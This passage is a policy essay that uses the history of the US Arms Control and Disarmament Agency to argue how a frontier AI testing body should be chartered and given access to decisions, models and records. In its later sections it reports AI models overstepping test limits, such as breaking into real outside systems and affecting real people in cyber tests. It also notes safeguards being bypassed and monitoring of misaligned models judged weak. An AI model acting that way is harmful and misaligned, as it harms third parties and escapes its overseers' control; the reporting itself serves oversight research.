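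The conference report, which FAS printed, describes a compromise in which the House got its separate agency and the Senate got a clause placing the director under the direction of the Secretary of State. Graham, however, remembers the House version as the winner. The House approved the final bill by 253 to 50 on 23 September, and Kennedy signed it three days later.

### What the Act gave the agency

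The *Arms Control and Disarmament Act* (1961) made ACDA's director the chief adviser on arms control to both the president and the Secretary of State. It also gave him "primary responsibility within the Government" for arms control, "under the direction of the Secretary of State". The encyclopedia article *Arms Control and Disarmament Act (1961) and Amendments* says this arrangement was nicknamed a "dual hat".

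The director ran research under the president's direction and negotiations under the Secretary's. A director who disagreed with the Secretary could therefore tell the president so, but could not take a different line with the Soviet Union. Kennedy had wanted slightly more. His letter described a director working under both the president and the Secretary, with direct access to the president on condition that he told the Secretary what he had advised and when. Kennedy also wrote that he intended the director to attend every NSC meeting on disarmament, but Congress did not put that into the law.

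Congress gave ACDA broad research powers. The law listed 13 fields, from detecting nuclear tests to the effect of disarmament on industry, and the director could pay universities and companies to work on them. One field was the arms control implications of overall American foreign and defence policy, which entitled ACDA, a very small agency, to study what the large ones were doing. *Letter from President Transmitting Disarmament Agency Bill to Congress*, an early draft of Kennedy's message in the CIA's files, explains that the agency was meant to avoid relying mainly on other agencies for the research behind its proposals.

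Congress added safeguards to these powers. The president could appoint, with the Senate's consent, a General Advisory Committee of up to 15 people to meet at least twice a year. Sonnenfeldt recalled that members of Congress wanted the committee as a monitor to make sure "peaceniks" did not take over.

Everyone who worked for the agency, including consultants and people on loan from other departments, needed a full background investigation before starting. The Senate had wanted the State Department's security office to make the final decision in doubtful cases. The conference committee gave that decision to the director and limited the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) to cases where the first check turned up something worrying. It also dropped a rule that would have required the same investigation for contractors who saw nothing secret. These investigations could take two to nine months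 and cost up to $800 a person, which would have been far out of proportion to a small university contract.

The most important limit was that no action under the act "or any other law" could oblige the United States to disarm or reduce its forces except through a treaty or further legislation. Because of this limit, the Nixon administration had to ask both houses of Congress in 1972 to approve the first agreement limiting Soviet and American offensive missiles, which was not a treaty.

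Nowhere did Congress give the agency authority over a weapon or over another department. ACDA could study, advise and, under direction, negotiate.

### Opponents and rivals as designers

*The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989), by the political scientist Terry Moe, offers a general explanation for laws like this one. Moe argues that an American agency usually needs votes from people who would rather it did not exist. If they cannot stop it, they bargain over its structure and ask for outside monitors, slow procedures and narrow powers. Supporters know that their opponents may win the next election, so they try to protect the agency with detailed rules, which make it harder for opponents to take over but also harder to run. Presidents resist those rules because they want control.

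Amy Zegart thinks this fits domestic regulators better than security agencies. In *Flawed by Design* (1999), a study of how the NSC, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the CIA began, she argues that foreign policy has fewer powerful interest groups and wins legislators fewer votes, so Congress mostly leaves the design of these agencies to the executive branch. Within that branch, the existing departments fight hardest, because a new security agency nearly always takes something from them. The president has other priorities and often lets them win.

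Zegart's account fits 1960 very well, when State and Defense defeated Kistiakowsky's plan with little involvement from Congress. It also explains several less prominent clauses of the 1961 Act. ACDA could borrow another agency's staff or facilities only with that agency's consent. It could see nuclear weapons data only if the Atomic Energy Commission, which built the weapons, approved both the person seeing it and ACDA's security procedures. If the president wanted to move arms control work from another department into ACDA, either house of Congress had 60 days to block the move.

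But Congress did far more in 1961 than Zegart's theory predicts, and Moe's fits better. Sceptics won the words "arms control" in the agency's name, the monitoring committee, the strict investigations and the ban on disarming without Congress. Congress also authorised only $10 million, so the agency had to return for more in 1963 and 1965. Moe's prediction about supporters fits less well, because they wrote in almost no protection against a hostile future president. The director had no fixed term and no removal protection (a legal rule that lets a president dismiss an agency's head only for stated causes). Perhaps supporters did not think they needed it with a friendly president in office.

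The Act's wording gives a fair idea of which clauses would last. It made most of what the sceptics wanted mandatory. Nobody "shall be permitted" to start work without clearance, and "no action shall be taken" to disarm without Congress. But the provisions the agency needed in a dispute were optional. The president was "authorized", but not required, to set up procedures for sharing information between departments and for bringing the director's disagreements to him. Kennedy issued an order on coordination in August 1962, but a later president could neglect it. The main exception was research, which Congress "authorized and directed" the director to do. Goodby counts the team of scientists ACDA recruited among the agency's strengths, since the State Department had nothing like it.

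Access to decisions turned out to be the weakest part of the agency's design. Graham, who defends the agency's record, concedes that a director's effectiveness always depended on personal relationships with the president, the national security adviser and the Secretary of State. Michael Krepon, who worked there under President Carter, writes that it "never felt independent". The Arms Control Association's *Not with a bang but a whimper* (1999) likewise ties the agency's effectiveness to the president's interest in arms control. When ACDA's leaders negotiated its merger into the State Department in 1997, one of their central demands was a written right to attend NSC meetings, because Kennedy had only said he intended to allow it.

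The Act also did not protect the agency's budget, which the Nixon White House cut by 30 per cent in 1973, according to Graham. Even so, the agency's structure survived, and a later director rebuilt the agency. Graham thinks this would have been much harder if it had already been an office inside the State Department.

### Clauses for an AI body's charter

A law creating a frontier AI body, whether standalone or embedded, should settle these points in its text:

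- **Purpose.** State what the body is for, so that a cabinet secretary cannot change its mission by announcement, as the Commerce Department did with its testing centre in 2025.
- **Access to the president.** Give the head a right to send findings to the president and to attend NSC meetings on frontier AI. The head of a host department may add comments but not hold the findings back.
- **Disagreements.** Require, rather than permit, a procedure that takes serious disputes to the president by a deadline and ends in a written decision.
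- **Research.** Direct the body to run its own tests, and let it hire outside laboratories without another agency's consent.
- **Secrets.** Do not let the agency that owns the relevant intelligence decide alone who may see it. The National Security Agency could otherwise hold the position that the Atomic Energy Commission held over ACDA.
- **Clearances.** Let the head make the final decision, set a time limit, and exempt contractors who handle nothing secret.
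- **Leadership.** Fix the head's term, say on what grounds the president may end it early, and name who takes over when the post is empty.
- **Money.** Authorise funds for several years at a time.
- **Advisers.** Make the advisory committee compulsory, and apply conflict-of-interest law to it in full. Congress exempted ACDA's advisers from much of that law, which would be a mistake for a committee that will want members who understand AI companies.
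- **Limits.** Spell out what the body cannot do without further legislation, such as banning a whole class of models. Sceptics will ask for this anyway, and it may cost less than the other things they could ask for.

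## Giving the agency a voice where decisions are made

A president who sets up a body like ACDA employs people to disagree with his own departments. A well-known argument for doing this deliberately, called multiple advocacy, comes from the political scientist Alexander George. Departments quarrel over policy anyway, and George (1972), in *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, proposed turning their quarrels into an organised debate for the president's benefit. The president has to make sure that somebody argues for each option worth considering, make up for differences in the advocates' resources, and correct faults in the process before they distort his choice.

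Making up for differences in advisers' influence matters most to a small agency. George's notes list several sources of that influence: access to the president, the president's trust, responsibility for carrying out the policy, and the ability to find allies in Congress or the press. A staff member told to play devil's advocate usually has none of these. George cites an account of Vietnam policy in which such dissenters became "domesticated", meaning their colleagues got used to hearing them out and then carried on as before.

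An issue can fail to reach the president when nobody has a reason to raise it, as happened with biological weapons before President Nixon decided to give them up. Within the government only the Army really wanted the weapons, and within the Army mainly the branch that specialised in them. But neither the Secretary of Defense nor the Secretary of State would accept the political damage of recommending a change, and the question reached Nixon only through a new system of studies ordered by the NSC. George takes this example from I. M. Destler, a scholar of the foreign policy bureaucracy.

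Destler (1972), in *Comment*, nevertheless objected that George had carefully defined the job of the official who would manage the debate but had not explained where that official's leverage would come from. He also quoted Kennedy's aide Theodore Sorensen, who had observed that a president choosing between opinions is also choosing between people. According to Sorensen, the president will tend to favour the person who must carry out the decision over a "mere 'kibitzer'", and will be slow to overrule a cabinet member whose prestige is at stake. This is a serious problem for any body that only gives advice.

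The evidence on multiple advocacy is encouraging but thin. *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making* (2002), a review that George co-wrote, concludes that the practices helped governments uncover avoidable errors, but that governments had applied them too unevenly to evaluate them cleanly. The person managing the debate may also start taking sides. *Foreign Policy Under Carter Testing Multiple Advocacy Decision Making* (Moens, 1990) examines four episodes and argues that President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, turned from a broker into an advocate.

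### Why two rivals find more than one neutral official

Hiring one official to give the arguments on both sides can fail even if the official is perfectly honest. The economics paper *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why, and *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) gives a compact version of its model, which the following example uses.

Suppose a president can expand a weapons programme, cut it or leave it alone. There may be good evidence for expanding it and, separately, for cutting it. If the president sees only one kind of evidence, he acts on it, and if he sees both or neither, he leaves the programme alone. Officials search for each kind of evidence, and each search has a 60 per cent chance of finding something. Nobody can measure how hard an official has searched, so rewards have to depend on what the president decides, and an official gets credit when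 his work leads to a change in the programme.

An official who looks only for the case for expansion earns a reward 60 per cent of the time. If he looks for both cases, he earns it only when exactly one search succeeds, or 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48 per cent of the time. The second search is extra work that lowers his chance of a reward. A bigger reward for change does not help, because it also makes the one-sided search more attractive. Rewarding him when the programme stays the same does not help either, because he can earn that reward by doing nothing.

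If each search succeeds only 30 per cent of the time, the second one does raise his chance of credit, from 30 to 42 per cent. But it adds 12 percentage points for the same effort that first added 30, so the president would have to offer him much more to do the second search.

Now suppose one official gets credit only for expansion and a rival gets credit only for cuts. With the original 60 per cent odds, each wins only when his own search succeeds and the other's fails, which happens 24 per cent of the time. A reward worth a little over four times the effort is enough to make both of them search. On average they find 1.2 pieces of evidence, against 0.6 for the single official. If the president relied on the single official, nobody would look for a case for cuts. There would be one to find 60 per cent of the time, and in those cases the president would make a different choice from the one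 that both searches would support.

The example assumes that officials cannot forge or hide evidence, which is probably too optimistic about government departments. Beniers and colleagues also point out that if one advocate finds something early, the best outcome the other can hope for is no change, so he will stop looking unless someone rewards him for that outcome as well. One solution is to have the advocates take turns, as when a finance ministry examines a budget request after the spending ministry has made its case, though this takes longer. An AI testing body would usually go second, since the developer will already have prepared the case for release. If the politicians it answered to gave it credit only for visible changes, it would have little reason to keep looking for problems in a model that everyone else wanted to release.

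### The Limited Test Ban Treaty

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been negotiating a ban on nuclear tests since 1958. A total ban was difficult because the instruments of the time could not reliably tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Western governments wanted inspections on Soviet territory. A limited ban would cover only tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which existing sensors could detect well enough.

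Goodby, who worked on the test ban at ACDA, describes what the other parts of the government wanted:

| Official or agency | Position in 1962 and 1963 |
|---|---|
| Dean Rusk, Secretary of State | Preferred a declaration by the four nuclear powers that they would not spread nuclear weapons technology |
| State's European bureau and policy planners | Were absorbed in a plan for a shared NATO nuclear force |
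| Llewellyn Thompson, State's chief adviser on Soviet affairs | Wanted broad talks with the Soviet leaders about all their differences |
| Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense | Supported a total ban |
| Joint Chiefs of Staff | Did not object to either draft in 1962, but had turned against both kinds of ban by July 1963 |
| Atomic Energy Commission | Disliked a total ban, but its leaders generally supported a limited one |
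| CIA | Doubted that anyone could verify a total ban, and expected Moscow to refuse a limited one |

In the summer of 1962, a limited ban had few determined opponents in Washington, but hardly anyone thought the Soviet Union would accept it, and no large department made it a priority. ACDA's director, William Foster, was at first more interested in a total ban. He came to see that having an alternative ready would be useful if the talks on inspections failed.

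ACDA's staff drafted both treaties that summer. Alan Neidle, a lawyer at the agency, wrote most of the limited one, and on 4 July Goodby gave a preliminary text to a diplomat at the British embassy. The British thought the Soviet Union would accept only a very simple treaty, and the draft developed into one. The Committee of Principals, where the heads of the departments met to settle arms control policy, spent most of its time on the inspection rules in the total ban and passed the limited treaty with little discussion.

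American and British negotiators presented both drafts in Geneva on 27 August 1962. President Kennedy and British Prime Minister Harold Macmillan said they preferred the total ban but could accept either. The Soviet Union rejected both immediately.

The Cuban missile crisis followed in October. In December the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered to allow two or three inspections a year, believing that an American negotiator had privately suggested that number. The United States had recently asked for twenty, and Kennedy did not think the Senate would accept only two or three. Talks in New York broke down in January 1963, and Khrushchev felt that the West had spurned his offer.

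Macmillan revived the effort on 16 March, when he wrote to Kennedy suggesting a new approach to Khrushchev at the highest level, possibly through special envoys. The idea came from his ambassador in Washington, David Ormsby-Gore. Thompson told Rusk he was "suspicious" of the letter and thought Khrushchev was too preoccupied with his quarrel with China. Kennedy's reply of 28 March largely followed Thompson's advice, though it included a draft of a joint letter to Khrushchev. Macmillan sent back a revised draft on 3 April.

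ACDA's access to decisions made a visible difference at this point. On 10 April Foster sent McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, his own version of the letter, written by Goodby. It played down Macmillan's idea of a summit and kept the test ban separate from Rusk's declaration on the spread of nuclear weapons. Bundy forwarded it to London the same day, explaining that Kennedy had not had time to read it. The next day Kennedy used ACDA's text when he discussed changes with Macmillan by telephone. Rusk, just back from Europe, then had his declaration put on an equal footing with the test ban, but the letter still proposed sending envoys to Moscow about the test ban. It went out on 15 April.

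Khrushchev accepted the envoys on 8 May, in a letter full of complaints. On 10 June Kennedy announced that the United States would stop testing in the atmosphere, a step Foster had recommended to him twice the previous year. On 2 July Khrushchev said for the first time that he could accept a limited ban without a halt to underground tests. The Moscow talks began on 15 July and ended ten days later with a treaty based on the text of August 1962.

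### Would the treaty have waited without ACDA?

Goodby thinks it "likely" that, without ACDA, the key decisions would have waited for Kennedy's expected second term. The published summary of his essay is more cautious, saying only that the treaty "might not" have been concluded under Kennedy. Goodby was a participant assessing his own work, but he openly acknowledges the other causes and makes the same claim about Macmillan's pressure.

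Kennedy's role was the most essential. He wanted some kind of test ban from the start, approved both drafts and overrode the priorities of his Secretary of State. Macmillan reopened the question in March 1963 when Washington might have let it drop. The limited treaty stalled for almost a year because the Soviet Union would not discuss it, and ACDA could do nothing about that. Goodby acknowledges that the missile crisis is generally thought to be the main reason Khrushchev became interested again.

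Having a text ready also seems less important than Goodby suggests. It let the negotiators finish in ten days, but the treaty was short and the idea was not new. In June 1961, before ACDA existed, Thompson himself had recommended reviving an earlier Western proposal to ban atmospheric and undersea tests. A competent team could probably have drafted the treaty in the weeks after Khrushchev's speech.

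The case for ACDA's contribution in April 1963 is stronger. Most of its test ban experts had come from the State Department and would still have been working on the problem without ACDA, but they would have been working for Rusk, who preferred a different agreement, and their drafts would have had to get past Thompson. Foster could send a competing letter straight to Bundy. ACDA therefore probably sped up the treaty, at a time when the leaders on both sides had become willing to sign one. A few months could have mattered a great deal, since Kennedy was assassinated that November.

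Foster had a right to speak, and his agency also conducted the negotiations, so in Sorensen's terms he was one of the people who would have to carry out the decision.

### The Nonproliferation Treaty

ACDA's next large project, the Nonproliferation Treaty, brought it into open conflict with the State Department. The treaty, concluded in 1968, commits countries without nuclear weapons not to acquire them. The department's European specialists were promoting the Multilateral Force, a fleet carrying nuclear weapons that several NATO members would operate together. One purpose was to give West Germany a share in nuclear defence so that it would not want its own bomb. The Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to give West Germany some control over nuclear weapons, and would not sign a treaty that allowed it.

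Both sides in Washington therefore wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, but they disagreed about whether to reassure Bonn or Moscow. ACDA officials pointed out that American support for the fleet was blocking the treaty. In August 1964 Thompson advised Rusk against even assuring Moscow that the United States would keep control over the use of the weapons, because he thought this would harm important American interests, mostly in Germany. The plan for the fleet later faded, which removed this obstacle to the treaty.

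Graham says that ACDA argued for the treaty "almost single-handedly" within the executive branch, and that it might never have existed without an independent agency. Goodby traces the treaty partly to Rusk's interest in a declaration against spreading nuclear weapons. The two accounts are compatible if Rusk wanted the goal while his department defended a plan that stood in the way. Graham also says that Rusk believed in ACDA's role and supported it. A less tolerant Secretary of State, with authority to direct ACDA's negotiations, might have made its campaign very difficult.

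This example supports having a separate advocate more strongly than the test ban does, because ACDA was arguing against a plan that a powerful department wanted. An office inside State's European bureau could hardly have argued for years that the bureau's main project was a mistake.

### How Kissinger went around ACDA

The law that had helped Foster gave the same rights to his successor, Gerard Smith, who became director in 1969. Smith led the American delegation to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) with the Soviet Union. In 1972 the talks produced a treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles and an interim agreement limiting offensive missiles.

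According to Krepon, Smith knew the subject as well as Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, and perhaps better. But Kissinger kept the government's experts busy with analytical studies while he handled the important diplomacy from the White House in private talks with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Smith could be negotiating without knowing what Kissinger was offering elsewhere, and the Secretary of State, William Rogers, did not know either.

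ACDA did get its views across on the substance. It annoyed both Nixon and Kissinger by warning against leaving missiles with multiple warheads unrestricted and against building nationwide missile defences. The treaty did prohibit nationwide defences, but the interim agreement left loopholes whose consequences, Krepon writes, took another decade to control. A fuller hearing for Smith might not have closed them, because the American military wanted multiple warheads and Nixon might still have kept them.

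Graham lists the SALT agreements among the successes that depended on ACDA's independence. This is partly right, since Smith's delegation did much of the detailed work. But Nixon and Kissinger did not tell Smith about other negotiations, and they broke no law by doing so. The 1961 Act entitled the director to give advice, but it did not require the president to keep him informed or to wait for his opinion.

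In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) define formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. A superior can always overrule a subordinate, but she usually won't if the subordinate knows much more than she does and wants roughly the same things, because she might pick something worse. In that case the subordinate has real authority without formal authority.

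In their model, the superior learns enough to choose for herself with probability *E*, and the subordinate learns enough to make a recommendation with probability *e*. The superior therefore follows the subordinate's recommendation with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*. If a busy president has a 20 per cent chance of learning enough about an issue and his agency has a 70 per cent chance, the agency in effect decides 56 per cent of the time. If a well-informed national security adviser raises the president's chance to 80 per cent, the agency's share falls to 14 per cent, although its expertise and legal rights have not changed.

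Being overruled also discourages the agency from learning. In this example, an extra hour of research is only a quarter as likely to affect the outcome as before, so it is worth a quarter as much to the agency's staff. If a president regularly bypasses the agency, it may become less worth consulting.

Kennedy fits one half of the model well, because in April 1963 he was short of time and edited a letter that others had drafted. Nixon and Kissinger fit the other half. They wanted to run the negotiation themselves, took the trouble to master it, and did not share all of ACDA's aims.

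Aghion and Tirole found that overload and urgency both tend to increase a subordinate's real authority, since the superior has less time to investigate. But George warns in his notes that an international crisis strains debate among advisers just when the president most needs it. Both can be true, because urgency strengthens whichever adviser is already in the room and can leave an absent agency worse off.

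A leader may also rationally stop listening to a well-informed adviser. In a model by Park and Squintani (2024), a leader can consult an adviser who shares his views but has poorer information, one who is more biased but better informed, or both. If consulting them is even slightly burdensome, he may have to choose between them. An agency whose purpose is to argue for restraint will often look like the more biased adviser to a president who wants to move fast, so it has to be noticeably better informed than his other advisers for him to keep consulting it.

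### Who decided on Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

The American decisions on AI models in June 2026 resemble SALT more than the test ban. Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June, and on 12 June it announced that the Commerce Department had ordered it to block foreign access to them. According to *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026), the order followed reports that officials had found ways around the models' safeguards, and it forced the company to shut the models down. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Egan, 2026), by a former legal adviser at the NSC and the State Department, discusses the controls as "unprecedented".

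Two days later a senior official gave a somewhat different explanation, blaming Anthropic's reaction to the government's concerns, which had damaged trust in the company (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Commerce lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day (The Jerusalem Post, *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*).

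OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 without a government order. CP24's *OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 rollout after Trump administration request* (2026) reports that the company restricted the launch because the White House asked it to. OpenAI gave the model to a small group of vetted partners and shared their details with the authorities, according to the company's account in The News International's *OpenAI delays public launch of GPT-5.6 amid US government vetting* (2026). *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". The company also agreed to give the government a preview of its latest models, according to *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* (Combs, 2026).

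In Aghion and Tirole's terms, Commerce had the formal authority over Mythos and Fable, but the White House and the Treasury held much of the real authority. Transformer judged that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had less influence over the outcome than several people outside his department. With GPT-5.6, the White House had real authority without using any formal authority. OpenAI may have agreed to its request because it had just seen what Commerce could do to a competitor.

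The testing centre, CAISI, had little of either kind. When the White House first responded to Mythos, seven officials reportedly took part in the discussions. They included Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the national cyber director and the Commerce under secretary responsible for export controls, but nobody from the centre. Its head, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on the model's technical abilities, and he held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday.

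Transformer judged that the centre was also peripheral to the decision on GPT-5.6. Its account of how little the centre's tests counted rests partly on unnamed sources. The centre's testers may have been among the officials who found the weaknesses in the safeguards, in which case their work started the affair. But if the real issue was whether the government trusted Anthropic, no test result could have settled it. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, because nobody had to record what the centre found or how the decision-makers used it, and in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments.

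Fall's position at CAISI was weaker than Smith's had been. Smith had a legal right to advise the president, led the formal negotiations and could speak as the head of an agency. Fall ran a unit two levels below a cabinet secretary who was not the most influential person in the discussion. Measured against George's list, CAISI had no regular access to the president, no responsibility for carrying out the restrictions and few allies outside the executive branch who could see its findings.

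### Making it costly to go around the agency

A law cannot force a president to take advice, but it can make deciding without advice slower, more visible or more embarrassing.

A guaranteed seat at meetings is the obvious first step, and ACDA's leaders negotiated for one in 1997. It would have helped in June 2026, when the centre was absent from the first discussions and others were left to interpret its work. But SALT shows that a seat is not enough. Although Rogers was Secretary of State and a member of the NSC, Kissinger bypassed him as easily as he bypassed Smith, because the real decisions happened outside the meetings. The agency also needs the right to see the papers and to know about any parallel talks with a company or a foreign government.

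A required written opinion is harder to avoid. Congress could provide that an order imposing or lifting a restriction on a frontier model has no legal effect until the testing body has stated in writing what it tested, what it found and how confident it is. The official who signs the order would have to respond in writing. Elected leaders and their appointees would still make the decision, but there would be a record if they ignored the findings. The written opinion would also protect the testers from blame for a decision that was based on trust or politics.

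Such a rule needs an exception for emergencies, since Commerce acted against Mythos and Fable within days of their release. An urgent order could take effect immediately and expire after, say, 14 days unless the centre had delivered its opinion. The restrictions in the Anthropic case lasted nearly three weeks, so keeping them in place that long would have required the centre's opinion.

The rule has to cover informal pressure as well as formal orders. Otherwise, officials could avoid it by asking a company to hold back a model, as they did with GPT-5.6. The duty to obtain an opinion should begin whenever a federal official asks a developer to delay or limit a release.

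Reports to Congress give the body a second audience. Graham recalls that Congress regarded ACDA as its own creation and defended it for many years. However, presidents can reasonably expect confidential advice, and they would soon stop consulting an agency head who took every lost argument to Congress. A sensible compromise would be to send the relevant committees a classified notice whenever the government acts without the body's opinion or against it. The notice would state the finding and the decision but leave out the private discussions in between.

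Finally, Sorensen's remark about kibitzers suggests giving the testers some part in carrying out decisions. For example, when the government restricts a model until the developer fixes a weakness, the testing body could certify that the fix works. Officials who wanted to restore access quickly would then have a reason to involve the testers early, much as Kennedy needed the people who would negotiate his treaty.

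## Securing access to models and secret information

A testing body can change a decision only if it knows something that the others involved in the decision don't. For frontier AI, a few companies hold most of that knowledge, and the intelligence agencies hold much of the rest.

### Levels of access

Companies can open their work to an outside examiner to very different degrees.

| Access to | What an examiner can detect | What stays hidden |
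|---|---|---|
| The public interface | Ways around the safeguards, and harm that any user could cause | Every problem that exists before release |
| A model before release | The same faults, early enough to delay the release | Abilities that the safeguards mask |
| A model with safeguards removed | What the model could do for someone who stole it or defeated the safeguards | How the company uses its models internally |
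| Internal models never meant for release | Dangers that arise inside the company, such as an AI agent evading its monitors | Why the model behaves as it does |
| Training and testing records | Past incidents, gaps in safeguards, and causes of bad behaviour | What staff know but never wrote down |
| Interviews with staff | Which records to ask for, and where staff disagree | What staff don't know or won't say |

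Britain's AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos 5, with the model's cyber safeguards switched off, by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately left the model connected to the internet, which was its standard practice at the time but no longer is. A body that gets this kind of access therefore needs the skill to contain the models it tests.

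Testing just before release can come too late. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before the public uses them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic has since disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that it has no plans to release. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents used inside the companies that develop them.

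Records can reveal problems that the company has missed. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found a fourth only because, while assembling transcripts for METR in August, it came across a set that the first search had overlooked. A wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts turned up no others as serious. The lapse in The Next Web's headline is another example. Anthropic went eleven months without running its bioweapon filters on its contractors' conversations with its models, and no test of the public product would have exposed that.

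### Access by agreement in the United States

CAISI can test only what companies agree to show it. Its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, in place since August 2024, cover major new models before and after release. It made deals with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

Executive Order 14409 created a second voluntary route, for models with advanced hacking abilities. The order makes government access subject to confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk and intellectual property protections. It also lets officials help a developer choose the "trusted partners" who receive a model early. Officials can share the classified assessments with developers "as appropriate".

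The order still leaves large gaps. The White House text counts the 30 days of access back from the date a company plans to give the model to trusted partners, so a model the company keeps for itself has no such date. The text also does not specify whether the government gets a version without safeguards, and it does not mention training records or interviews.

The framework that officials finished in August may fill some of these gaps, but the White House had still not published it by mid-October. Writing at that time in *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system and asked which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, AISI could lose access to American models under a framework that Britain's Parliament cannot read.

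There may be good reasons to keep the tests secret, since a developer could train a model to pass them. Those reasons don't apply to the length of the review, the kinds of access or the number of companies taking part. Without these facts, Congress can't tell whether companies are keeping their promises, or what the government is promising them in return.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's 2026 study of Anthropic shows how much access a company may grant voluntarily. Between 12 August and 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much Anthropic's research had sped up and how much of the speed-up came from AI. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment,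 though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The data covered unreleased models, but Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that METR neither requested nor received access to try them.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 times or 3 times would not be surprising. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that a redaction had happened and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. The report states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

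Readers can therefore check only part of the argument. In the published analysis of test scores, the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method. METR's judgement that the true figure is about two rests partly on the hidden evidence. METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and an outsider can't tell whether another competent team would have read it the same way.

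The private records also changed how METR read Anthropic's risk report. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below a factor of two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

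The October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) had narrower access, relying solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review and did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from models acting against their developer's intentions was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But after seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

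This is more than any American official is known to have learned about a company's internal research, and Anthropic deserves some credit for allowing criticism. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it later promised METR "employee-like access" to narrow the gap between what evaluators and the company know. But during the autumn assessment Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and partway through it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

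Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions was that the details could speed up other developers. Withholding them serves Anthropic's commercial interests, but the safety concern is real if rapid progress is the danger. The harder problem is that METR had nobody else to show the evidence to. A government body with a legal right to the same records could give them to a second team of cleared reviewers, or to a congressional committee in a closed session, without publishing them.

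### Disclosure laws in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires some disclosure. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months.

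The last duty is unusual because it covers models that the public may never see. Developers must also report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended to follow California's law closely, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

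Under both laws, officials mostly receive what companies report about themselves. California's emergency office usually prepares for earthquakes and wildfires, and SB 53 gives it no power to test a model or search the transcripts behind a summary. Even an honest report based on Anthropic's first search in July would have left out the fourth incident. Still, a company takes a legal risk if it makes a false statement to a state, and regular reports give investigators somewhere to start.

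SB 53 also has a sensible rule on secrecy. A company may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the full text for five years. California exempts the confidential reports from its public records law, so the emergency office can read them without having to release them to the public. These laws may not last. According to the law firm Pillsbury, a bipartisan draft in Congress would temporarily override certain state AI laws. If Congress did that without creating a federal duty to report, the states would lose their information and the federal testers would gain nothing.

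### Compulsory access in the European Union

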